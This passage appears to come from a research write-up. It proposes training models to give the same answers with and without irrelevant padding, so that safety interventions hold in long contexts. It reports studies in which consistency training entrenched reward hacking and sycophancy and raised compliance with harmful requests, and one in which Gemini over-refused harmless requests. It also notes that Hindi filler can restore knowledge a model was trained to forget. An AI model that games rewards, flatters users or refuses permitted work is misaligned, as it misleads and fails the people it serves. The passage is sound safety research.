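| HH-RLHF, short prompts | 44.7 | 52.3 |
| BeaverTails, short prompts | 46.4 | 50.8 |
| *LongSafety* questions without their contexts | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| *LongSafety* questions with their contexts | 54.5 | 63.7 |

Two standard sets of short safety data produced little gain. But when the short prompts contained the same questions as the long ones, the models achieved more than 60% of the full gain. Short-prompt safety training therefore partly carries over to long prompts, and the choice of questions seems to matter about as much as the context around them. No run used general long-context data alone, so its share of the gain is unknown, but the small gains in the second and third rows suggest it was minor.

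This helps explain the mismatch Lu and colleagues found between safety on short and long prompts. Both the tasks and the prompt lengths covered in training matter. The gains also extended to prompts longer than the 32,000 tokens used in training, though unevenly. At 128,000 tokens, training on the *LongSafety* data alone improved Qwen by 15 points and Llama by 1.4. Much of the context in these tasks is relevant or itself harmful, so the results are only indirect evidence about padding.

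### A padding-augmented objective

Together, these findings suggest a way to make a narrow intervention hold in any context. It remains a proposal, because researchers have tested its parts only separately. A developer would first carry out the intervention as usual and freeze a copy of the result, f₀. A second copy, f, would then learn to give f₀'s answers when the prompt also contains padding:

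L = the average over x, r and c of KL(f(x, r, c) ‖ f₀(x, r))

Here x is a request, c is sampled padding and r is any added text that should affect the answer, such as a correction to a fact or a clause from a contract. The frozen model always receives x and r but never c. In many examples r would be empty, so the frozen model would receive only x.

As in on-policy training, f would generate the answers and f₀ would score them. Output matching is safer because it works wherever the padding goes. Activation matching could be added when the padding comes before the request, because the two prompts then share the most tokens.

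The padding should vary in four ways, and some values should never appear in training. The values in this table are only examples.

| Property | Used in training | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Fiction, encyclopedia articles, unrelated chat | Random tokens, computer code |
| Script | Latin, Cyrillic, Chinese | Devanagari, Arabic |
| Length | 16 to 8,000 tokens | 32,000 and 128,000 tokens |
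| Position | Before or after the request | Both sides at once |

Training should include as many examples with 100 to 200 tokens of padding as with 4,000 to 8,000, because dilution depends on how many times the padding doubles in length. The evaluation could start from the agent tests by Hadeliya and colleagues, which varied the kind, position and length of the padding.

The experiment also needs a control for padding training itself, which may make any model better at handling long inputs, whether or not it has had the intervention. Suppose a tuned model's score with padding rises from 60% to 80%, but an untuned model given the same padding training rises from 20% to 40%. The intervention's effect is 40 points both before and after padding training, so it has become no more robust. A fair test would compare four models, with and without the intervention and with and without padding training.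 A fifth, trained on its own answers to clean prompts, would show whether self-training alone has an effect.

CoRE already applies a limited form of this objective to fact edits by penalizing variation between prefixes. For guardrails, splitting the input into chunks may take fewer resources. In unlearning, the objective could stop Hindi filler from restoring an ELM model's answers, but it would only hide the knowledge in more contexts without removing it.

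Training on long prompts takes a lot of compute. Sun and colleagues reduced the compute needed by processing each long context only once per step, which cut training time by 42% at 8,000 tokens compared with ordinary preference training. They found that 8,000 tokens gave a good balance of compute and performance for a model with a 32,000-token window.

### Learning the padding instead of invariance

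A model could satisfy the objective by learning to recognise and ignore Shakespeare. It would then pass every test that uses Shakespeare as the irrelevant text, but fail when the irrelevant text is server logs.

The persona experiments give some reason for optimism. Output training on facts about Hitler stopped a Gemma model from adopting any of 43 other personas, and training on facts about Gandhi worked just as well. But all those prompts had a similar format, and the position of the facts can change the result. Gautam and colleagues gave persona facts to the model they had trained to stay calm under rejection. Its average alignment score rose from 52.6 to 62.5 out of 100 when the facts came before the question, but fell from 77.8 to 48.0 when they came after it. Although that model had no training on persona facts, its results show why tests should cover both positions.

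Training with one kind of padding left out at a time, then testing on that kind, would measure the problem. If the retained effect is high for the kinds used in training and low for the one left out, the model has learned to ignore only the kinds it was trained on. If it is learning something more general, adding more kinds should narrow the gap. Researchers could also search for irrelevant passages that break the intervention, since Han and colleagues' attacker found weaknesses that their fixed test had mostly missed.

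### Copying mistakes from clean prompts

The frozen model's answer to the question without irrelevant text becomes the target, even when that answer is wrong. For example, Tülu 3 denies that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when asked the question by itself, but does so less often after unrelated conversation. The proposed objective would train it to deny this in both cases.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, observed this kind of harm in models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave.

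| Trained flaw | Average change after output training | Average change after activation training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 points | −55.2 points |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 points | −17.2 points |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 points | +18.8 points |

Irpan and colleagues had reduced sycophancy with the same two methods. Their models were rarely sycophantic on clean prompts, but Africa and Mani's often were, so their training targets already included sycophantic answers. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses behaviours that vary from prompt to prompt and reinforces stable ones. If they are right, it should reinforce a narrow intervention that works reliably on clean prompts, whether or not the intervention is correct.

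Filtering the clean answers first, as Irpan and colleagues did, catches only the mistakes that someone thought to look for. To measure how many the filter misses, a researcher could add a few known errors to the intervention's training data, run the usual filter, and count how often those errors appear in answers to padded prompts before and after padding training.

### Ignoring context that matters

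A model that learns to ignore added text may ignore too much of it. The Gemma model that resisted harmful personas also stopped adopting harmless ones. When given 32 facts about a figure such as Marie Curie, it adopted that persona 97% of the time before training and never afterwards. Some developers would want that, but a user who supplied the facts to set up a role-play would not. Irpan and colleagues warn that their tests might have missed a loss of attention to detail.

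The relevant text r in the objective is meant to prevent this, and Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it can, since their model got better at finding relevant documents among irrelevant ones. A good test would use pairs of long documents that differ in one sentence, where that sentence changes the right answer to the request in only one of the two. If the training worked, the model should change its answer only for that document.

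Someone still has to decide what counts as irrelevant. Pairing requests with random documents mostly avoids this problem, but even a random document can be relevant. A long passage in Hindi may be a fair hint that the user would like a reply in Hindi, and a model trained to match its English answer would learn to ignore that hint. Training could penalise only changes in the reply's content, not its language.

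### Spreading a flaw more widely

When a bad behaviour depends on context, the contexts that suppress it limit the damage. Training the model to give the same answer with and without irrelevant text removes that limit. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar when they matched a persona to the default assistant and reward hacking spread to other prompts. In another example, Gemini refused harmless requests because the training included only requests it should refuse.

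Some side effects have no obvious link to the training target. In Africa and Mani's experiments, a separate test showed that compliance with harmful requests increased in 489 of 494 runs, with the average score rising from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models were deliberately flawed, and most of the runs used other forms of consistency training, so the figure may not apply to padding. Still, a developer can't assume that behaviours outside the training set will remain unchanged.

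Invariance also makes faults easier to find, because a fault that appears in every context will show up in a test on clean prompts, unlike one that depends on context. A developer should therefore look for faults and correct them before padding training, then repeat the same checks afterwards, with and without padding. Those checks should include harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones, and behaviours that neither the intervention nor the padding training was meant to change.
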